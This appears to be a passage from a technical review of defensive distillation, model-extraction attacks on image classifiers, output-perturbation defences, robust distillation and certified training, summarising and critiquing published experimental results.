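Both methods assume that the attacker has images like those the target classifies. Truong and colleagues measured how much this matters by distilling a CIFAR-10 network with 95.5% accuracy, using up to 50,000 images from different sources. CIFAR-100 images, which are similar photographs, gave a substitute with 93.5% accuracy. House numbers gave 66.6%, handwritten digits 37.2%, and random noise 10.0%, which is no better than guessing. A network that classified house numbers was much easier to copy, and even noise gave a substitute with 84.1% accuracy.

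This is one of the few attacks in which the researchers considered a raised temperature. They tried temperatures (T) of 1, 3, 5 and 10, using the same T for both networks and multiplying the loss by T². They reported only one accuracy for each source of images, so the effect of temperature is unknown.

Their main method needs no existing images. A generator produces inputs on which the substitute and the target disagree as much as possible, while the substitute learns to match the target on them. The attacker cannot compute the target's gradients, so they estimate the generator's gradients by making a small random change to an image and observing how the disagreement changes. The substitutes reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries, and 95.2% on house numbers after 2 million.

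Here the researchers left the temperature at 1 and compared estimated logits instead, minimising the sum of their absolute differences. Matching probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence gave only 76.7% on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to the divergence's gradients, which shrink as the substitute approaches the target and give the generator little training signal. Using log-probabilities without correcting for the constant gave 73.2%.

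Better generators have since reduced the number of queries needed. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports a substitute with about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.9% for the target, after 5,000 queries that returned probabilities. With the same number of queries, five earlier methods, including Truong and colleagues', stayed between 10.7% and 13.4%. Probabilities gave better substitutes than labels in the study, both for the new method and for the earlier ones. This is consistent with the *ADS-C* result, because the benefit of probabilities depends on the target's confidence and on the images the attacker sends. The study's figures measure accuracy and do not show how well adversarial examples would transfer.

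### Altering the probabilities a service returns

A developer can make distillation harder by changing the model or its answers. *MISLEADER* (2025) proposes an ensemble of distilled models as a defence, and tests it against attackers who receive probabilities and those who receive only labels. Ullah and Khojasteh change only the probabilities the model returns, adapting antidistillation sampling, a method other researchers devised for language models.

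The developer first trains a small proxy network to stand in for the attacker's unknown student. They then make two copies of it, with the weights of one shifted slightly in the direction that makes the proxy worse and the weights of the other shifted the opposite way. For each query, the difference between the two copies' log-probabilities gives every class a score Δ. A positive score means that the worse copy considers the class more likely, so a student that learns to favour the class should also get worse. The service returns

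softmax(log p + λΔ)

where λ sets the strength of the alteration.

In this simple form, the method hurt the developer more than the attacker. At λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-100, the student lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy, but the service's own predictions lost 12.2. The scores take no account of how narrowly the top class leads. A rival class j overtakes the top class t when

λ · (Δ_j − Δ_t) > z_t − z_j

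and for images with a small gap this happens early.

For each image, ADS-C uses the largest λ, up to the requested value, that keeps the top class ahead by a small margin, so the service's predicted classes never change. In the experiments, the attacker queried every training image once and trained a student at T = 1. With λ = 3, the student's accuracy fell from 47.3% to 30.0% on CIFAR-100, from 81.4% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 47.8% to 34.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

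An attacker can avoid this damage by discarding the probabilities and training on the labels alone. ADS-C leaves every label correct, so students trained on labels still reached about 47% on CIFAR-100 and 82% on CIFAR-10. Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge this and argue that any accurate service must reveal its labels. They claim that the altered probabilities are worse for training than the labels, and the results support this. But students trained on labels alone matched an undefended student, so an attacker who knows about the defence loses very little.

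The experiments also did not test adversarial examples. The student's agreement with the target on CIFAR-10 fell from 83% to 52%. This drop probably makes transfer harder, but weak substitutes have produced transferable examples before.

### Raising the temperature of the returned probabilities

Confident outputs leave the alteration little to change, so Ullah and Khojasteh tested whether the service should soften them first. They returned softmax(z / T) with T = 2 and T = 4, and with T as high as 12 on CIFAR-10.

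Softening by itself sometimes helped the attacker. At T = 4, the student gained 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it lost 1.0 point at T = 4 and 6.5 at T = 12. The softness of the outputs does not fully explain the difference, because the median top probability was 0.42 both on CIFAR-100 at T = 4 and on CIFAR-10 at T = 10, where the student lost 5.2 points. The researchers conclude that softening helps when the teacher's small probabilities contain useful information about how the classes resemble one another.

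These gains and losses apply to an attacker who always trains at T = 1. An attacker who receives enough digits of each probability could soften unsoftened outputs, or undo the service's softening by multiplying the log-probabilities by T. The service's temperature matters more when the service rounds its answers, because softening moves information into digits that rounding keeps.

Softening also made a weak alteration much more effective, but at the service's expense. At λ = 0.2, the changes in accuracy were:

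| Temperature of the returned probabilities | Student, CIFAR-100 | Student, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.1 points | −0.4 points |
| 2 | −3.0 points | −5.8 points |
| 4 | −17.8 points | −27.7 points |

(Each figure compares students trained on outputs produced at the same temperature, with and without the alteration.) At T = 4, the service's own accuracy fell by 25.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 29.1 on CIFAR-10.

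Both effects have the same cause. Dividing the logits by T shrinks every gap by that factor but leaves the scores Δ unchanged, so a rival class needs only 1/T of the former strength to overtake the top class. If F(λ) is the share of predictions that change at strength λ without softening, the share at temperature T is

F_T(λ) = F(Tλ)

This formula predicted losses of 26.9 and 30.1 points for the service at T = 4, close to the measured values. When the researchers plotted the student's loss against the service's, the results for all three temperatures fell on a single curve. This is probably because the logarithms of the returned probabilities equal z/T + λΔ plus a constant, and multiplying them by T gives z + TλΔ plus a constant. Softening to T with strength λ therefore returns the same information as using strength Tλ without softening.

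The per-image limit in ADS-C would stop softening from changing any predictions, so Ullah and Khojasteh also tried combining the two. They used a gentler form of softening that lowers only the top logit, and only for very confident predictions. The harm to honest users is then the distortion of the probabilities, which the researchers measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original ones. On CIFAR-100, the most aggressive softening produced a divergence of 0.49 before ADS-C had altered anything. At equal distortion, ADS-C alone reduced the student's accuracy by 1.0 to 3.8 points more than the combination did on CIFAR-100, and by 1.0 to 2.2 points more on CIFAR-10. The combination was better only at low distortion, where neither version reduced accuracy much, and by less than one point. The researchers therefore left softening out of their defence.

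## Later versions, other kinds of data and robust distillation

By 2017, attackers could get around defensive distillation by compensating for its masked gradients or by transferring adversarial examples from a substitute model. Papernot and McDaniel accepted that both attacks worked and revised the method to stop them. The revision keeps the two rounds of training but leaves the softmax temperature at 1 throughout.

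### Labels that record uncertainty

The revised soft label records how uncertain the teacher is about each training image. To measure this, the developer leaves dropout on after training the teacher. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units, so the teacher's logits for the same image vary from one pass to the next. The developer runs each image through the teacher N times and computes

σ(x) = (1/N) Σ_m Σ_j (z_j^m − z̄_j)²

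where z_j^m is the logit of class j on pass m, and z̄_j is its average over all passes.

The student has one more class than the teacher, an outlier class for inputs unlike the training images. Its label for image x is

k_correct = 1 − α · σ(x) / σ_max

k_outlier = α · σ(x) / σ_max

and every other class gets 0. Here σ_max is the largest uncertainty of any training image, and α sets how much weight uncertainty receives.

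Suppose a teacher with three classes gives an image logits of 10, 6 and 2 on one pass and 8, 6 and 4 on another. The averages are 9, 6 and 3, and the squared differences from them add up to 2 on each pass, so σ is 2. If σ_max is 8 and α is 0.9, the outlier class gets 0.9 · 2/8 = 0.225, and the whole label is 0.775, 0, 0 and 0.225. At this α, the outlier class gets more than half the probability for any image whose uncertainty exceeds 56% of the maximum. One unusually uncertain image can also distort all the other labels by raising σ_max. If σ_max were 80, the outlier probability in the example would fall to 0.0225.

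These labels omit the information that Papernot and colleagues had credited for the original defence's success. Every wrong class gets 0, so the student no longer learns that an ambiguous 7 looks like a 1. The revision also drops the raised temperature and has little in common with the original beyond training one network on another's output.

Papernot and McDaniel also added a term to the student's loss to protect against very small changes:

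−γ · max( max_{j≠l,n} z_j(x) − z_l(x), κ )

where l is the correct class, n is the outlier class, γ is 0.0005 and κ is 40. As printed, the term has no effect on a correctly classified image. The difference between the logits is then negative, so the outer maximum is always 40, and a constant has no gradient. The intended term was probably γ · max(max_{j≠l,n} z_j − z_l, −κ), which rewards the student for keeping the correct class's logit up to 40 above those of the other real classes. A gap of 40 would make each of those classes about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ times as probable as the correct one, so this term could bring back some of the saturation that had masked the gradients.

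### Tests of the revised defence

Papernot and McDaniel tested the revision on MNIST with a small convolutional network, 20 dropout passes and an α of 0.9. Accuracy fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, and the student assigned fewer than 1% of ordinary images to the outlier class. More passes improved the defence up to about 20 and made little difference beyond that. With a larger α, the student caught more adversarial examples, but at 1.0 and above it also rejected more ordinary images.

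They counted an attack as defeated if the network gave the altered image its original class or labelled it an outlier. An undefended network failed on 90.8% of examples from a fast gradient attack, 92.2% from JSMA and 96.0% from an optimisation attack of the Carlini and Wagner type. The revised network handled a large fraction of the fast gradient and JSMA examples correctly when the L2 size of the change was below 4. The optimisation attack still succeeded when its confidence margin was between 2 and 2.5.

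An L2 change of 4 is large compared with the average of 1.76 that Carlini and Wagner needed on an ordinary MNIST network. But neither the fast gradient attack nor JSMA minimises the L2 change, so their failures do not show that the nearest adversarial examples are that far away. The fast gradient attack was apparently also untargeted, in which case it only had to lower the correct class's probability. That can push an image into the outlier class, which counts as a success for the defence. An attacker who knew about the outlier class would aim for a real class instead.

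For the transfer test, Papernot and McDaniel trained substitute models with the same architecture and data as the target, some undefended and some with the revised defence. Transferred examples succeeded about as often as direct attacks, whereas against the original defence they had succeeded much more often than direct attacks. This suggests that the revision masks gradients much less. It is weaker evidence of robustness, since attacks that are poor at finding small changes can fail equally often whether direct or transferred. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary and used only MNIST.

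### Malware classifiers

Researchers also applied the original method to other kinds of data, starting with malware, where attackers have a strong practical reason to fool the classifier. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) tried it on networks that label Android apps as malicious or harmless. The networks took 545,333 yes-or-no features as input, such as whether the app uses a particular system call.

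The attacker had full access to the network but had to keep the malware working, so they could only add features, at most 20, of the kind an app declares in its manifest file. At each step, the attack computed the derivative of the "harmless" probability with respect to every permitted feature and added the feature with the largest derivative.

The attack succeeded on 64.0% of the malware that an undefended network had previously recognised. This network had two layers of 200 units and was trained on batches containing 40% malware. Distillation reduced the success rate to 38.5%, the best result in the study. It also reduced accuracy from about 98% to between 93% and 95%, and the network missed considerably more malware even without an attack. The success rate does not reflect this decline because it counts only malware that the network recognised beforehand. Grosse and colleagues described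 the range of improvement as rather small.

Gradient masking may account for part of the improvement. The attack uses derivatives of a probability and stops when none of them is positive, so on a network with a saturated softmax it would stop before adding any features. An attacker could avoid this by ranking features by their effect on the gap between the two logits. With only two classes, this gives the same order as ranking by the derivatives of the probability. Grosse and colleagues did not try this in their study, which they published a month before Carlini and Wagner's first paper on the defence.

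Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, studied about 2.4 million Windows files. They ran each file in an emulator and recorded 50,000 features of its behavior. Their attacks changed one feature per step, for up to 20 steps, by removing signs of malware, adding signs of harmless software or alternating between the two. The researchers altered only the lists of features and assumed that a malware author could rewrite the program to match.

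Distillation at T = 10 made these attacks succeed much less often, while accuracy stayed about the same. A majority vote among three or five networks worked even better, and weight decay gave little protection. Stokes and colleagues attributed the effect of temperature to distillation smoothing the network's error surface. Enlarged logits would also produce this pattern, as they did on MNIST.

The study included attacks that chose features at random, but their results do not clearly distinguish these explanations. These attacks still used the sign of the derivative to decide whether a feature pointed towards malware, so rounding to zero could also disrupt them. Carlini and Wagner had published their repairs more than a year earlier, but Stokes and colleagues did not include an attack that rescaled the logits.

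### Text classifiers

Distillation gave almost no protection against an attack on text that depends less on gradients. In *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019) trained networks to sort news articles into four categories and to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

The attack, a version of one by Samanta and Mehta, ranks the words in a text by the gradient of the loss and works through them in that order. It deletes adverbs. For other words, it inserts or substitutes a word from a list of synonyms, common typing errors and words that occur in only one category. For instance, adding the word "Yukos" to an article about Olympic basketball changed its predicted category from Sports to World.

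| | Film reviews, no distillation | Film reviews, distilled | News, no distillation | News, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 78.0–82.5% | 75.9% | 72.8–74.4% |
| Attack success | 98.4% | 96.1–97.4% | 98.2% | 97.2–98.1% |
| Average number of changes | 14.8 | 17.3–19.3 | 3.5 | 3.9–4.5 |
| Transfer success | 25.0% | 19.9–25.3% | 36.9% | 32.3–33.7% |

The ranges cover temperatures of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Distillation made the attack slightly harder, but the average number of changes it needed was highest at T = 10 and lowest at T = 40 on both datasets. If higher temperatures protected the network, this number should have risen with temperature. Accuracy on film reviews fell by 6 to 10.5 percentage points, much more than Papernot and colleagues had seen on images.

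Soll and colleagues suggest that gradient masking did not help because the attack uses the gradient only to rank words, so the gradient's size does not matter. Even a useless ranking would only make the attack try words in a worse order.

Another possible explanation is their training procedure. They describe training the teacher as usual and raising the temperature only to compute the soft labels and train the student. A student that reproduces such labels at T = 20 has logits on the same scale as an ordinary teacher's, so resetting T to 1 does not necessarily saturate its softmax. They also gave the hard labels 10% of the weight in the loss, which could have enlarged the logits somewhat. The experiment may therefore have tested a form of distillation that masks gradients very little, and its result is weaker evidence about networks whose teacher was also trained at a high temperature.

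### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. An attacker can alter what the agent observes to make it choose badly. Many agents output a probability for each action, and a student network can learn to reproduce these probabilities as it would class probabilities.

The October 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats defensive distillation as one of five kinds of defence for reinforcement learning agents. Its summary table lists a method by Rusu and colleagues as effective against gradient-based attacks, although its text says the method was meant to transfer skills to smaller networks. The survey reports no attack success rates for any of the distillation methods, so readers cannot tell from the label "effective" how strong the attacks were.

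One method in the survey is intended as a defence. Qu and colleagues tested it on the video games Pong, Boxing and Freeway. Their loss requires no adversarial examples and has two parts. The first widens the gap in probability between the teacher's chosen action and the other actions. The second penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the observation.

In principle, a network could satisfy both parts just by enlarging its logits, which would bring the chosen action's probability close to 1 and the gradient close to 0 without moving any decision boundary. Whether this happens depends on the training, and testing for it would require an attack that uses rescaled logits or no gradients. According to the survey, highly adaptive attacks can get around defensive distillation, and distilled agents may remain vulnerable to gradient-free attacks.

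### Adversarially robust distillation

Papernot and McDaniel had suggested combining their revision with adversarial training. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) combined ordinary distillation with adversarial training in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, but their aim was to make small networks, suitable for phones, as robust as large ones.

Adversarially robust distillation differs from defensive distillation in two ways. The teacher is already robust, because the developer has trained it on adversarial examples. The student then learns to give the teacher's answer even when someone has altered the image. For each training image x, the developer

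1. uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a change δ, no larger than a fixed limit ε, that raises the student's loss on the correct label,
2. computes the teacher's probabilities for the original image,
3. computes the student's probabilities for the altered image, and
4. adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss is

L = λ · T² · KL( p(x) ‖ q(x + δ) ) + (1 − λ) · C_hard

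where p is the teacher's output and q the student's, both at temperature T. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and C_hard is the cross-entropy with the hard label on the original image. Goldblum and colleagues usually set λ to 1, which removes the hard labels.

In defensive distillation, the student could minimise its loss by copying the teacher on the training images alone, regardless of where its decision boundaries lay. In robust distillation, the loss rises when PGD finds an adversarial example within ε of a training image, so training pushes the boundary away from the images. This requires generating adversarial examples throughout training, which defensive distillation had avoided. Training one student took 41 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with about 5 for distillation on unaltered images.

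Goldblum and colleagues measured how many CIFAR-10 images a network still classified correctly after a 20-step PGD attack with full access to the network. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. ResNet18 is a standard image classifier with about 11 million parameters, and MobileNetV2 is a small one with 2.3 million.

| Network | Teacher | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
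|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary training | None | 94.75% | 0.0% |
| ResNet18, ordinary distillation | Ordinary ResNet18 | 94.92% | 0.0% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | None | 76.54% | 44.46% |
| ResNet18, ordinary distillation | Robust ResNet18 | 76.13% | 40.13% |
| ResNet18, robust distillation | Robust ResNet18 | 79.49% | 51.21% |
| MobileNetV2, adversarial training | None | 80.50% | 46.90% |
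| MobileNetV2, robust distillation | Robust ResNet18 | 79.47% | 50.22% |

The students trained by robust distillation outperformed their ResNet18 teacher, but that teacher was not especially good. Even the much smaller MobileNetV2 was more accurate than the teacher after adversarial training alone, both with and without an attack. The fairest comparison is between the MobileNetV2 networks trained with and without robust distillation. Robust distillation raised accuracy by 3.3 points under attack and lowered it by 1.0 point on unaltered images.

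Robust distillation also outperformed adversarial training alone under a stronger attack, PGD with 1,000 steps. A MobileNetV2 student distilled from a larger teacher kept 49.98% accuracy, compared with 46.51% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, robust distillation gave the small network 27.64% accuracy under the 20-step attack, close to its teacher's 28.36%, while adversarial training gave it 22.80%.

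Ordinary distillation from a robust teacher is much less reliable. It preserved most of the ResNet18 teacher's robustness, but a larger teacher with 45.75% accuracy under attack produced a student with only 5.46%. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) saw a similar failure with a seven-layer network in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They tested with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of several attacks, at the same limit of 8 levels. The teacher kept 42.48% accuracy. A student that learned from it on unaltered images kept 0.52%, while one that learned on altered images kept 41.64%.

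Hard labels can also undo the transfer of robustness. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled a robust teacher into MobileNetV2 on unaltered images, the student trained only on soft labels had 38.21% accuracy under attack. Giving hard labels 5% of the weight in the loss reduced this to 9.65% and raised accuracy on unaltered images from 76.86% to 91.58%.

### What temperature does in robust distillation

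In robust distillation, a high temperature increases the teacher's small probabilities, as in Hinton and colleagues' original method. Goldblum and colleagues used a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100.

The exact temperature hardly matters in ordinary distillation from a robust teacher. The student's accuracy under attack was 35.44% at T = 1 and between 38.21% and 38.65% at temperatures from 10 to 100. In the original defensive distillation experiments, by contrast, almost all the apparent protection came from raising the temperature. Here the robustness comes from the teacher, and a student of an ordinary teacher had none at T = 30.

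In that last experiment, Goldblum and colleagues, like Soll and colleagues, probably raised the temperature only for distillation, which would leave PGD with usable gradients. That would explain the apparent conflict with Katzir and Elovici's finding that untargeted attacks with many small steps failed on a network distilled at T = 30. The experiment confirms that soft labels alone give no robustness, but it is probably not an exact copy of the original defence.

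### What a certificate gives that a failed attack does not

An accuracy of 50.22% under PGD means that this one attack failed on 50.22% of the images, and a better attack might fool the network on some of them. JSMA's failures on distilled networks were misleading for the same reason.

A certificate is a mathematical proof about one image and one limit ε. It states that the correct class y has the highest logit for every permitted version x′ of the image:

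min over x′ and i ≠ y of ( z_y(x′) − z_i(x′) ) > 0

The proof covers every change within ε, including changes that no known attack would find. Enlarging the logits can make an attack fail, but it cannot create a certificate, because the proof does not depend on gradients or on the scale of the logits.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have such a proof. A network's true accuracy against the best possible attack lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under any actual attack. If a network has 65% certified accuracy and 68% accuracy under AutoAttack, its true accuracy is between 65% and 68%.

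However, the guarantee applies only to the images that someone has checked, and it does not cover changes larger than ε or of another kind, such as rotating the picture. Finding an exact answer can take impractically long, and faster methods use approximations that may fail to prove robustness even when the network is robust on that image.

### Certified training with a robust teacher

In 2017, Papernot and McDaniel considered it infeasible to prove robustness for deep networks. Since then, researchers have developed certified training, which makes networks easier to verify. Many methods use interval bound propagation, which computes a lowest and highest possible value for every unit in the network. If the inputs to a layer with weights W and constants b have midpoints μ and can vary by r in either direction, the layer's outputs have

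midpoint Wμ + b and radius |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, one applies the function to both ends of the interval.

The intervals always contain the true values but can be much too wide. Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each range from 0.4 to 0.6. Then x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If the next layer subtracts the second quantity from the first, interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.6 to 1.4, but the result is 2x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The method overestimates the range because it treats the two quantities as independent, although both depend on the same pixels. Training a network to keep these intervals narrow makes it easier to certify but usually less accurate.

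Melis and colleagues combined this with robust distillation in a method they call AD-CERT. Apart from extra regularisation, its loss is

L = (1 − β) · KL( p(x) ‖ q(x + δ) ) + β · L_IBP

The distillation term trains the student on an adversarial example that PGD has found. L_IBP is the cross-entropy computed from the worst logit gaps that the intervals allow, so it is never lower than the student's true worst-case loss. The constant β balances the two terms. Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on Tiny-ImageNet and found that lowering β improved accuracy both with and without an attack. Certified accuracy also improved at first but fell sharply once β became too small.

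AD-CERT uses a temperature of 1 in both training and deployment, so the student's probabilities do not become more extreme after training. Soft labels, unlike hard ones, give the gaps between the student's logits a finite target. Melis and colleagues suggest that this smooths the loss and so helps certified training.

The teacher and student had the same seven-layer architecture. In the table, ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1:

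| Dataset and ε | Teacher under AutoAttack | Student, unaltered images | Student under AutoAttack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

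The students' true robustness is known to within about 3.3 percentage points in every row. The teachers resist AutoAttack better in four of the five rows, but Melis and colleagues estimate their certified accuracy at about 0%, based on ten images per teacher, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. The teachers may well be robust on many images, but this has not been proved.

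Certifiability lowers accuracy more on harder images. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the student classified 53.69% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 73.55% for its teacher. The difference was 9.5 points at ε = 2/255, and on MNIST it was less than one point.

Melis and colleagues report the highest certified accuracy so far for ReLU networks on all five benchmarks, but the gains are only 0.01 and 0.03 points on MNIST and 0.31 to 0.48 points on the other datasets. When they reran AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 with the same settings for a separate comparison, its certified accuracy changed by 0.12 points at one value of ε and 0.24 at the other. The CIFAR-10 gains are only about 1.5 to 4 times these differences, so repeated training runs would be needed to confirm them. At ε = 8/255, SortNet, which has a specialised architecture, remains well ahead with 40.39% certified accuracy.
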